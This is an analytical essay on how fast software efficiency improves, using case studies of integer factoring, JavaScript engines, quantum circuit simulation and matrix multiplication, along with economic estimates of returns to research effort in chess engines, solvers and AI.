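AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* (2017) gives the size of number that people could factor with methods that work on any number:

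| Year | Digits | Average growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 20 | |
| 1980 | 50 | 3.0 digits a year |
| 1990 | 116 | 6.6 digits a year |
| 2009 | 232 | 6.1 digits a year |

The pace of factoring progress roughly doubled in the 1980s. According to Lehigh University's chronology, a team at Sandia National Laboratories factored a 69-digit number between 1981 and 1983, which narrows the date of the acceleration a little, to about four to six years after 1977. The pace did not rise again after the prizes began in 1991.

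The evidence for the earlier trend is thin. The figures for 1970 and 1980 come from a later essay by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, who gave them as rough impressions. The continued fraction method, the first factoring method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of digits, also appeared in 1975, two years before RSA. It might have produced some of the acceleration even without RSA.

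### How the factoring methods work

The fast methods look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. To factor 1,649, for example, dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 itself leaves 114, the difference 114 − 80 = 34 should share a factor with 1,649. Both are divisible by 17, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97.

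The trick worked because 32 and 200 have only small prime factors, which makes it easy to see that their product is a square. For large numbers, a program has to collect a huge number of such remainders and then find some whose product is a square. Pomerance's quadratic sieve, from the early 1980s, finds these remainders quickly. The number field sieve, first used around 1991 on numbers of a special form, works with smaller candidates, which are more likely to have only small factors.

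In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) describe how they set a modern record by factoring RSA-240, a 240-digit number from the prize list, with the number field sieve. Choosing a good mathematical setup took 76 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Collecting 8.9 billion relations took 794 core-years. Finding the right combination of relations meant solving a system of equations with 282 million rows, which took 83 core-years.

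### Separating software from hardware in the factoring record

The number of digits in a record is a poor measure of efficiency because the computation used for each record also grew, about ten-thousand-fold between 1990 and 2010. AI Impacts suggests comparing that growth with the growth one would expect from the size of the numbers.

Standard formulas make a rough version of this possible. For a number N, with ln the natural logarithm, the work grows approximately as:

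quadratic sieve: exp[(ln N)^(1/2) × (ln ln N)^(1/2)]

number field sieve: exp[1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

Boudot and colleagues warn that the second formula leaves out a correction large enough to hide many real speedups. The formula does work well over short ranges. It implies that factoring a 250-digit number takes about 2.7 times as much work as factoring a 240-digit one. The team's computation for RSA-250 took roughly 2,700 core-years, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), compared with 953 for RSA-240, a ratio of 2.8.

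Between 116 digits and 232 digits, the growth in work is:

| | Growth in computation |
|---|---|
| Quadratic sieve, by formula | About 210 million-fold |
| Number field sieve, by formula | About 1.25 million-fold |
| Computation that record-setters used | About 10,000-fold |

If the two methods needed about the same amount of computation at 116 digits in 1990, and later refinements of the number field sieve helped equally at every size, then by 2009 software had reduced the computation needed to factor a 116-digit number about 125-fold (1.25 million ÷ 10,000). For a 232-digit number the reduction was about 21,000-fold, because the old method would have been so much slower at that size. The doubling times are 2.7 years and 1.3 years. Both estimates could be off by a large factor, but the gap between them is a clear case of software gains that grow with the size of the problem.

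Switching to the number field sieve explains a factor of about 170 at 232 digits, slightly more than half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The sieve was first used to set the record for factoring general numbers in 1996, with a 130-digit number, so about half of the gain arrived within six years of 1990. The rest came from refining the sieve.

### Factoring since 2009

Public records then stalled for a decade. RSA-768, the 232-digit number factored in 2009, took almost 2,000 core-years on a 2.2 GHz processor. RSA-240 took 953 core-years in 2019, although by the formula it should be 2.25 times harder. Software and hardware together therefore improved the work done per core about 4.7-fold in ten years (2.25 × 2,000 ÷ 953). Boudot and colleagues say that a comparison with the 2009 record has "very limited meaning" because the processors differ so much.

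A related problem, the discrete logarithm, provides a cleaner test. Its difficulty protects another common form of encryption, and it can also be solved with the number field sieve. The 2016 record took about 4,000 core-years for relation collection. On the same type of processor, the new program would have needed 3,100 core-years for a problem 2.25 times harder. That is a 2.9-fold software gain (2.25 × 4,000 ÷ 3,100) in about three years, or a doubling time of two years. LORIA, the laboratory in Nancy where several of the record-setting team work, credits various algorithmic improvements in its announcement of the record.

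Many of these ideas were not new, so factoring still had a small software overhang after four decades of attention. Boudot and colleagues call some of them "folklore ideas" that specialists had known for years. One is batch smoothness detection, which tests many numbers for small factors at once and had never before contributed to a factoring record for general numbers. The team also simulated the whole computation in advance to choose better settings.

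In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 260-digit RSA-260. According to kjfriedo's Slovak-language news post, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used no new algorithm but moved the demanding parts of an existing open-source program to graphics processors, with help from AI coding agents. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days and cost an estimated $414,000. A member of the RSA-250 team told Hall that RSA-260 should need roughly three times as much work as RSA-250, or about 8,100 core-years. By that estimate, each GPU did the work of about 600 of the cores used for RSA-250.

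Lu estimates that the cost of sieving, the step that collects relations, has fallen about tenfold compared with the best publicly known method. If software accounted for the entire drop, its efficiency would have doubled about every two years since 2020. New hardware accounts for some of the drop, so software probably improved more slowly.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports factoring a 270-digit number with the AI system Claude on September 19, 16 days after Lu found his factors. In November Google DeepMind's AI agents found a cheaper way to attack 1,024-bit keys, which have about 309 digits, but keys of 2,048 bits and above remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Later that month Germany's cybersecurity agency began reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048. Paganini (2026, *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*)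 found no public evidence for it.

### JavaScript engines

A reader of Grace's survey cited a 134-fold JavaScript speedup from 2002 to 2012. Browser makers began competing hard partway through that period, so the figure doesn't show how much of the speedup came after the competition began.

Rival JavaScript engines were already speeding up before one apparent trigger, the release on September 2, 2008, of Google's Chrome, whose engine Google advertised as fast. In June 2008 the developers of WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, announced an engine 1.6 times as fast as the one in Safari 3.1. In September they announced a successor more than twice as fast again, and more than ten times as fast as the engine in Safari 3.0, which was less than a year old. These figures imply a gain of about threefold between Safari 3.0 and Safari 3.1, which Apple released in March 2008. On a logarithmic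 scale, about half of the year's gain had therefore arrived by March 2008 and about two-thirds by June.

Dating the urgency to Chrome's launch would put much of the response before its cause. The browser rivalry had probably begun by 2007, when Firefox was taking users from Internet Explorer and the WebKit team published its own speed test, SunSpider. The team measured the gains above on that test, which may have made its engine look faster than it was.

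The browsers used techniques that researchers had developed for the programming languages Smalltalk and Self in the 1980s and early 1990s. In JavaScript a program can add properties to an object at any time, so a simple engine searches for a property by name whenever the program uses it. A faster engine stores the location where it last found the property and checks there first. It also translates frequently used code into machine instructions while the page is running. As with MIP, much of the work was building known ideas into a widely used product.

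### Simulating Google's quantum circuit

In October 2019 Google announced that its 53-qubit quantum processor had taken 200 seconds to produce a million samples from a random quantum circuit, and estimated that Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, would need 10,000 years. The claim gave other researchers an exact target and a strong reason to beat it, although that reason was prestige more than revenue.

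IBM replied within days that Summit could do the job in 2.5 days if it also used its disks for storage. IBM never ran the job, but its calculated time was about 1.5 million times shorter than Google's estimate. The gap arose because Google had based its estimate on a method that did not suit the machine, not because anyone had improved the software that much in a few days.

Later gains came mainly from tensor networks, which represent a circuit as many linked tables of numbers. The order in which a program multiplies the tables can greatly change the amount of computation. Suppose table A has 10 rows and 1,000 columns, B has 1,000 rows and 10 columns, and C has 10 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying A by B first and then by C takes 200,000 multiplications. Multiplying B by C first gives the same answer but takes 20 million. A network for Google's circuit has far more tables, so finding a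 good order matters much more.

In 2021 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang produced the million samples in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs. They used about 7,680 GPU-hours, roughly 216 times fewer than the 1.66 million that IBM's plan would have needed on Summit's 27,648 GPUs. Part of the reduction came from matching the low accuracy of Google's processor, whereas IBM's plan would have given exact results. In 2024 another Chinese group finished in under 90 seconds on 1,432 newer GPUs, faster than the quantum processor. That took about 36 GPU-hours, more than 200 times fewer than in 2021, though faster chips contributed to the reduction.

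Half of the logarithmic gain over IBM's estimate had arrived by 2021, two years into a period of nearly five, which is close to steady progress. More than half of the gain over Google's estimate had arrived within days. When nobody has tried to improve a baseline, even a brief critique of it can look like a burst of progress.

### Dense matrix multiplication, an urgent problem with little left to gain

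Most of the computation in neural networks consists of multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers, so matrix multiplication became extremely valuable once companies began investing heavily in deep learning after 2012. In 1969, Volker Strassen had shown how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the schoolbook method's eight. Applied repeatedly to blocks of larger n-by-n matrices, his method needs about n^2.81 multiplications instead of n³. By 2024, others had lowered the exponent to below 2.372.

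These results have had little effect on real machines. Each application of Strassen's method saves one multiplication in eight. For the 4096-by-4096 tables in Schardl's MIT lecture, a program could apply it five times before reaching blocks of 128 by 128. That would cut the multiplications to (7/8)⁵, or 51 percent, of the original number, so the program would run less than twice as fast even if all its other work took no time. Extra additions, temporary storage and data movement use up much of that gain, and rounding errors grow. The methods with the lowest exponents have so much fixed overhead that they would be faster only for tables too large for any computer.

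Better coding of the schoolbook rule also offered little, because scientific computing had relied on tuned libraries for decades. By the late 2000s the best of these ran at about 90 percent of a processor's peak arithmetic rate on large tables, so their users could gain at most a further 11 percent from the same rule on the same chip. Schardl's Python program could be sped up more than 100,000-fold because it was so inefficient to begin with.

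Chip designers instead responded to the demand by building hardware around the schoolbook rule. Engineers also switched to less precise numbers, which saves time but makes the arithmetic less accurate.

### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Total gain | Years to half of the gain on a logarithmic scale | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a 232-digit number | RSA, 1977; prizes, 1991 | About 21,000-fold, 1990–2009 | 6 of 19 | At most tenfold in 2020–2026, including the move to GPUs |
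| JavaScript in WebKit | Browser rivalry, 2007–2008 | Over tenfold, late 2007 to September 2008 | About 0.5 of 1 | More than twofold in three months, mid-2008 |
| Simulating Google's circuit | Google's claim, 2019 | About 46,000-fold, 2019–2024, including newer GPUs | 2 of nearly 5 | About 200-fold in 2021–2024, including newer GPUs |
| Dense matrix multiplication with a tuned library | Deep learning, after 2012 | Less than twofold | Too small to date | Little room below the chip's peak rate |

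The factoring row starts in 1990 because the earlier figures are too rough to convert into costs. Its six years therefore don't measure a delay after 1977.

Gains came fastest where a product had not yet used many known techniques, as in JavaScript, or where a new target drew people to a task that few had tried to optimize, as in circuit simulation. Matrix multiplication was more valuable than either but gained least, because programmers had already tuned it before it became economically urgent. How much people have already worked on optimizing a problem seems to matter at least as much as how urgent it becomes.

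### Whether urgency caused the gains

Faster software can also increase demand. Better MIP solvers, for example, have made more applications worth building. If sales rise because a solver has improved, a forecaster who treats the sales as the trigger will wrongly attribute the earlier gains to them. Selection can also mislead forecasters. Grace notes that MIP came to people's attention after the fact because of its speedups, so we can learn little from its history about urgent problems whose software failed to improve.

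This problem affects factoring less. RSA became popular because factoring was slow, so faster factoring did not create the demand for RSA. Faster factoring can still affect how much an attack is worth, because old keys remain in use. In 2018 Boudot and colleagues bought a network switch that came with a 768-bit key, a size that academics had broken nine years earlier.

A theoretical advance can also attract investment, as Karmarkar's method did in linear programming, where AT&T built a product around it. Both the idea and the investment contributed to the gains that followed, and a forecaster cannot tell from the dates alone how much was due to each. But they can at least check whether the techniques behind the gains existed before the problem became urgent. In JavaScript they did, which makes it more likely that competition, rather than a new discovery, explains the timing.

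The strongest check is a comparison with a similar problem that received less attention. Factoring and discrete logarithms come close to allowing this, because the same algorithm handles both. The 768-bit record came in 2009 for factoring and in 2016 for discrete logarithms, which encouraged the belief that discrete logarithms were much harder. When Boudot and colleagues solved both at 795 bits with the same software and hardware, discrete logarithms took only 3.3 times as much computation. They call the earlier timeline misleading. Their threefold gain in about three years also suggests that discrete logarithm programs had more room for improvement in 2016 than the record implied. Factoring's famous prize list may explain part of the seven-year gap, though discrete logarithms also protect valuable data and are somewhat harder.

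The prizes had no clear effect on the pace of factoring. The size of the largest numbers factored grew about as fast in the 1980s as it did after the contest began in 1991. Records stalled soon after the contest ended in 2007, but setting a record also requires someone willing to pay for the computers.

### What economists have measured

Economists face a similar difficulty when they measure how research responds to market size, because a good invention enlarges its own market. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004) avoided it by studying how the aging of the American population affected drug development. When a large generation reaches middle age, the market for the drugs it needs grows for reasons unrelated to new inventions. Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 percent increase in the potential market for a category of drugs led to about 4 to 6 percent more new drugs in that category.

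Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2015) used data from many countries and found a much smaller response, about 0.23 percent more new drugs for a 1 percent larger market. At that rate, doubling the market yields 17 percent more new drugs. Both studies show that research follows demand, but their estimates of the strength of this response differ by a factor of about 20.

David Popp (2002) also measured the delay, using American energy patents from 1970 to 1994. When energy prices rose, inventors patented more energy-saving technology, and more than half of the full effect appeared within five years. Software needs no factories or clinical trials, so its response could be faster. These studies count patents and new drugs rather than measuring how much each invention improves performance, so they can't be used to estimate how much faster software would become with extra spending.

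## Estimating what extra research effort buys

To estimate how much faster software improves when more people work on it, a researcher needs records of effort and efficiency for the same field, and an equation that links the two. Most studies use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies.

### The Jones equation

Applied to software, the equation is:

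growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is software efficiency, I is research input, such as the number of people working on the problem, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate some of each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

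The exponent β describes how much harder further gains become as the software improves. If β is 0, they become no harder. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve a program half as fast once it has become four times as efficient.

Efficiency grows steadily when research input grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of input equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is then the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of input. If r is 2, doubling the input eventually quadruples efficiency. If r is 0.5, it raises efficiency by about 41 percent. Whether r is above or below 1 becomes important if AI systems do the research on their own software.

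### The Stockfish estimate

The chess engine Stockfish has detailed records of both research effort and efficiency, which few fields have. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used these records to fit the equation. They took 255 measurements of Elo ratings since 2013 and converted them into equivalent computing power, counting every 99 points as a doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the shared platform where developers try out proposed changes.

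Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish adopted its neural network. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a version of the equation whose random variation includes occasional sudden gains. They refitted it to 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much the results varied.

| | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

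According to these values, doubling the number of tests makes Stockfish improve 31 percent faster, and each doubling of its efficiency slows further progress by 28 percent.

Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests mattered. If it had no effect, a fit as good as theirs would arise by chance only about 0.4 percent of the time. They then fitted two models to the first 80 percent of the data, one with the number of tests and one without it. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the model that included the number of tests, which they consider only a slight advantage.

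The estimate of r also depends on how many Elo points count as a doubling of computing power. Halving that number would double r. The chess programmers' rule of thumb of 70 points would raise r to about 1.17. Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 suggests 126 points per doubling, because the 631-point gap in the developers' tests corresponds to a 32-fold speedup, or five doublings. That would lower r to about 0.65. The standard error of 0.15 does not include this uncertainty.

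### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

A common shortcut for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent a year, so the shortcut gives 0.55 ÷ 0.23 = 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

The shortcut assumes both quantities have settled into steady growth. Suppose ten programmers work on a program for ten years and make it four times faster. The number of programmers has not grown, so dividing the program's rate of improvement by their growth rate of zero gives an infinite r, even though hiring more programmers might have achieved very little.

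The shortcut has a similar problem with Stockfish. If r is 0.825, 23 percent annual growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. In the fitted model, most of the observed 55 percent came from the level of effort rather than its growth. Stockfish was still young and had many gains left to find, and the shortcut wrongly attributes those gains to the increase in testing.

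### How long a surge in progress lasts

Suppose the number of tests rises tenfold overnight and then stays constant. The growth rate of efficiency immediately rises by a factor of 10^0.392, or about 2.5. Further gains become harder to find as Stockfish improves, so growth returns to its old rate once efficiency has risen by a factor of 10^0.825, or about 6.7.

With constant input, A^β rises in a straight line over time, which gives a formula for the length of the surge:

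years above the old rate = (1 − 10^(−λ)) ÷ (β × old growth rate)

If the old rate is Stockfish's 55 percent a year, treated as continuously compounded, the surge lasts 0.594 ÷ (0.476 × 0.55), or about 2.3 years. The table compares this case with one where the number of tests never rises.

| Years after the rise | Efficiency with ten times the tests | Efficiency with the old number of tests | Growth rate with ten times the tests, relative to the old rate |
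|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 2.3 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 68 | 14.9 | 0.3 |

Most of the acceleration comes early. On a logarithmic scale, half of the 6.7-fold gain occurs in the first eleven months. Extending the first year's progress in a straight line on that scale would give an eightfold gain after two years, compared with 5.7-fold in the table.

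A much larger increase in effort does not make the surge last much longer. With a hundredfold rise in testing, progress stays above its old rate for 3.2 years, and no one-time increase can keep it there for more than 3.8 years. Efficiency grows at a constant rate only if effort rises about 2.3-fold each time efficiency doubles. Fast progress in linear programming lasted from 1988 to 2004, so if this equation applies, either effort kept growing or the difficulty of finding gains rose more slowly than in chess.

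The uncertainty in r greatly affects the gain because r is an exponent. Changing r by one standard error in either direction changes the gain from 6.7-fold to 4.7-fold or 9.4-fold. The length of the surge does not depend on the Elo conversion, because changing the conversion moves β and the old growth rate in opposite directions by the same proportion.

### Four fields with one output figure each

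Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for SAT solvers, linear programming (LP) and two areas of AI, computer vision and reinforcement learning. For computer vision, they looked at the computation needed to train image-recognition systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and efficiency means needing fewer trials. To measure research input, they counted how many people had published papers on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

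| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Median r | 90 percent range | Median efficiency gain before growth returns to its old rate, after a tenfold rise in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 3,500-fold |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 12-fold |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 27-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 38-fold |

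The last column gives 10^r for each median r, as in the Stockfish example. For SAT solvers, the 90 percent range for r corresponds to gains of 19-fold to almost 8 million-fold, which is too wide to be much use in a forecast.

The ranges are wide because each estimate uses a single output figure, the average pace of improvement over the whole period. The equation has three unknown constants, and determining them takes at least four measurements of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues instead started with a very broad assumption, which gave a 90 percent probability that r was between 0.03 and 37, and used the one figure to narrow it. The estimates depend partly on that assumption, and one figure was not enough to test whether the equation fits the field.

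The SAT figure is especially weak. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from the Time Leap Challenge's conclusion that software had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware, rather than from solver speeds. The earlier estimate from the challenge's results was about three years. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 4.2 with the two-year figure and 2.8 with the three-year one.

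The high r for SAT also reflects slow growth in the number of authors. The growth-rate ratios imply that the number of SAT authors grew by about 8 percent a year and the number of computer vision authors by about 64 percent. Computer vision software improved more than twice as fast as SAT software, but its estimated r is lower because its number of authors grew much faster.

### Poor measures of research input

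The number of authors is a rough measure of effort. Someone who wrote one paper in a year counts the same as someone who worked on the problem full time. Company engineers who don't publish aren't counted, even though commercial developers produced much of the improvement in linear programming.

Researchers also have to decide how broadly to define a field. Suppose a program's efficiency doubles every two years, while the number of people working on it doubles every year and the number working on similar programs doubles every four years. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the workforce gives an r of 0.5 with the narrow measure and 2 with the broad one. The choice matters most in new fields, where a narrow count starts very low and can grow quickly.

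Useful ideas also come from outside the field, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the effort behind language models. For example, these models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network and owe much to computer vision research (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*).

Stockfish's test counts measure how many changes developers tried, but not how good the ideas were or how long people spent on them. Tests also use computing power, so a rise in testing may come from more computers rather than more developers.

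Spending would be a more natural measure for a study of economic urgency, but a sudden rise in funding can push up wages. If spending rises tenfold and researchers' pay doubles, the money buys only five times as much work. With Stockfish's r, the gain before growth returned to its old rate would then be 3.8-fold instead of 6.7-fold.

### Inputs and outputs that rise together

Even good measurements may not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. If effort and efficiency both rise steadily, pairs of values with the same ratio fit the data equally well.

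Erdil and colleagues found an extreme case in American economic data for 1948 to 2014. They measured output as total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labor and capital does not explain. Its correlation with the estimated number of researchers was 0.974, so for separating λ from β, the 67 years of data were equivalent to about three independent observations. The data could not even rule out that researchers had no effect on productivity.

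The uncertainty matters for forecasts of a surge because r determines only the size of the gain before growth returns to its old rate. λ determines how sharply progress accelerates, and both exponents determine how long the surge lasts. If λ were 0.8 and β were 0.97, r would still be 0.825, but a tenfold rise in tests would make Stockfish improve 6.3 times as fast at first, instead of 2.5 times, and the surge would last 1.6 years instead of 2.3.

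Hardware usually improves at the same time as software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the 2024 estimates, suggests that better hardware may let researchers try more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. The effect could be large in AI, where computing power has grown very quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that the gains credited to researchers in estimates of r may have depended on this growth. If so, the estimates are too high for a future in which computing power grows slowly.

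### Money that follows promise

The equation treats effort as the cause of progress, but progress can also attract effort, as Karmarkar's method did in linear programming. If a new algorithm makes further gains easy for a few years, progress and effort will rise together even if the new researchers contribute little, and the estimate of λ will be too high. Conversely, if a company hires more people whenever progress stalls, high effort will coincide with slow progress, and the estimate will be too low.

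Economists usually deal with this problem by finding something that changes research effort but has no other effect on progress. The study of drug development described earlier used the aging of the American population. Erdil and colleagues looked for something similar for Stockfish but found nothing. They warn that the problem could overturn their finding that more testing speeds up progress.

An event such as a change in government funding rules could help estimate the effect of extra research effort on software if it suddenly gave some teams more money for reasons unrelated to their prospects. A contract or prize for a promising technique would not work, because the technique's promise, rather than the extra money, might explain the later gains.

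### An equation with no ceiling

In the Jones equation, gains become harder to find but never run out. With Stockfish's values and a constant number of tests, efficiency would eventually grow roughly with the square of time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes this unlimited growth as a byproduct of the equation's simple form, not a finding about technology. Any real program can be improved only so far, so the equation can become too optimistic as the program approaches its limit.

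The equation also puts no limit on how fast efficiency can grow. With Stockfish's values, it predicts that running about ten million times as many tests a day would double the engine's efficiency in a day. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this kind of extrapolation implausible. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and large teams need ways to divide the work and combine their results.

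Trammell proposes adding a cap on how much research effort people can use productively at one time. Better tools for dividing up work can raise the cap. In the past, a shortage of researchers probably limited progress more often than the cap did, so we can learn little from historical data about how high the cap is. A very large and sudden increase in research effort could reach it, and progress would then accelerate less than the Jones equation implies.

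### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later work has focused on AI. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25, based on the 2024 estimates, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. A tenfold rise in input speeds up progress by almost the same factor as in the Stockfish example, but efficiency rises about 18-fold before growth returns to its old rate, compared with 6.7-fold for Stockfish. Most of the difference comes from the lower β, which *GATE* treats as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

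Ho and Whitfill repeated the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models, this time using the number of papers as the main measure of input. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models had the highest estimate, with a 90 percent range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields start at 0.38 and 0.73.

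The average λ in these estimates was 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, and Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope the ratio r is still reliable even though the separate exponents are not.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total input grew at about 1.15 a year. They put the growth rate of software efficiency at about 1.1, and dividing that by the growth rate of input gives an r of about 0.96.

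This calculation uses the same shortcut that gave 2.4 for Stockfish, so it may mislead in the same way if AI progress is not in steady growth. It also omits outside research that OpenAI drew on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise the estimate of r.

The OpenAI estimate assumes that staff and computing power increase together. If a company hires more researchers without buying more computers for their experiments, the return to hiring may be only about a third as large, or about 0.32 here. Ten times as many researchers would then only about double efficiency before growth returned to its old rate.

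It is still unclear how far researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this and got opposite answers under different assumptions. More researchers can largely replace more computing power if small experiments are enough to develop new methods, but computing power becomes a severe bottleneck if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest AI systems.

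The output figures for AI are also uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates r at 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. He notes that published estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves differ by about a factor of ten. When researchers calculate r by dividing growth rates, any error in the estimated pace of progress changes r by the same factor.

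Part of the disagreement is about what counts as software progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of this progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. It also suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help more as training runs grow, so adding researchers alone might not produce the same gain again.

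Experiments could avoid some of these problems. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. The budgets would then not depend on which projects looked promising. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Such a test would have to separate the effect of crowding (λ in the Jones equation) from the rising difficulty of the task (β).

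METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has proposed a related measure called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human improve the solution to an optimization problem by the same amount. Finding it requires measuring how much each improves the solution at different budgets. Repeating these measurements across many problems could show directly how quickly the gains from extra spending diminish, at least over the length of an experiment.

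## Judging how much improvement is left

The Jones equation sets no upper limit on efficiency, so fitting it to a program's history can't show how close the program is to its limit. The size of the program's past gains can't show this either. Suppose programs A and B each became 1,000 times faster over twenty years, and each now takes 10 seconds. The best possible program would need 8 seconds for A's task and 0.01 seconds for B's. Despite their identical histories, A has a slack of 1.25 and B has a slack of 1,000.

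A program may have stopped improving because it is near its limit, because nobody is paying for the work, or because nobody has thought of the next improvement. Linear programming software had barely changed for a decade when many people judged it mature, and it then became thousands of times faster.

Forecasters can start from how often algorithms in general have improved, and then adjust for what they know about a particular program.

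### How often algorithms improve

The broadest survey is *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021). Sherry and Thompson listed the problems presented as important in 57 textbooks from 11 branches of computer science, roughly one textbook per branch for each decade since the 1960s. They grouped each problem with all the exact algorithms for it and called the group a family. The family for sorting a list by comparing its items, for example, has 18 algorithms. They then traced 113 families through more than 1,137 research papers.

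They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the input size n, for example from n² to n log n. The logarithm is base 2, so log n is about 20 when n is a million. One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The obvious method, from 1977, takes about n³ steps. By 1982 three improvements had reduced this to n², then n log n, then n. For a list of a million numbers, going from n³ to n² cuts the number of steps by a factor of a million.

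Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. At the other extreme, 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, because someone replaced a method whose work grew exponentially with one whose work grew much more slowly. The results depend heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Doubling time at that rate | Families that improved faster than hardware |
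|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 11.9 years | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 5.0 years | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

The hardware comparison uses a standard processor benchmark from 1978 to 2017. An earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, or about 32 percent a year.

Slowing the rate at which an algorithm's running time grows with problem size reduces computation more on larger problems. For nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the total gain is 15-fold with 100 items and about 4 million-fold with 100 million items. The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only on problems with more than about a trillion items.

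The families that barely improved may still have room to improve. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some had received little attention, some were already optimal, and some remained too hard to solve at these sizes.

Their data also give rough odds of a future breakthrough. In an average year between 1940 and 2019, an n³ algorithm had a 1.55 percent chance of being replaced by an n² one, and an n² algorithm had a 0.5 percent chance of being replaced by one that takes n steps. Over twenty years, those chances come to about 27 percent and 10 percent. Researchers improved 34 percent of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades, so the averages may be too high for long-studied problems.

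### How typical the famous solvers are

In 2010 the US president's council of science advisers wrote that in many areas gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its evidence was CPLEX's speedup of about 43,000 times on the production-planning model. Sherry and Thompson began their survey partly because nobody knew whether such cases were typical.

By their measure, the best-known cases improved unusually fast. LP software doubled in speed every 1.4 years between 1988 and 2004, or 64 percent a year, and chess engines improved by 54 to 59 percent a year in Hippke's comparisons. On problems of size one million, only 30 percent of the families improved faster than hardware, which improved by 32 percent a year. SAT solvers improved by about 26 percent a year, slower than hardware but still much faster than the median family.

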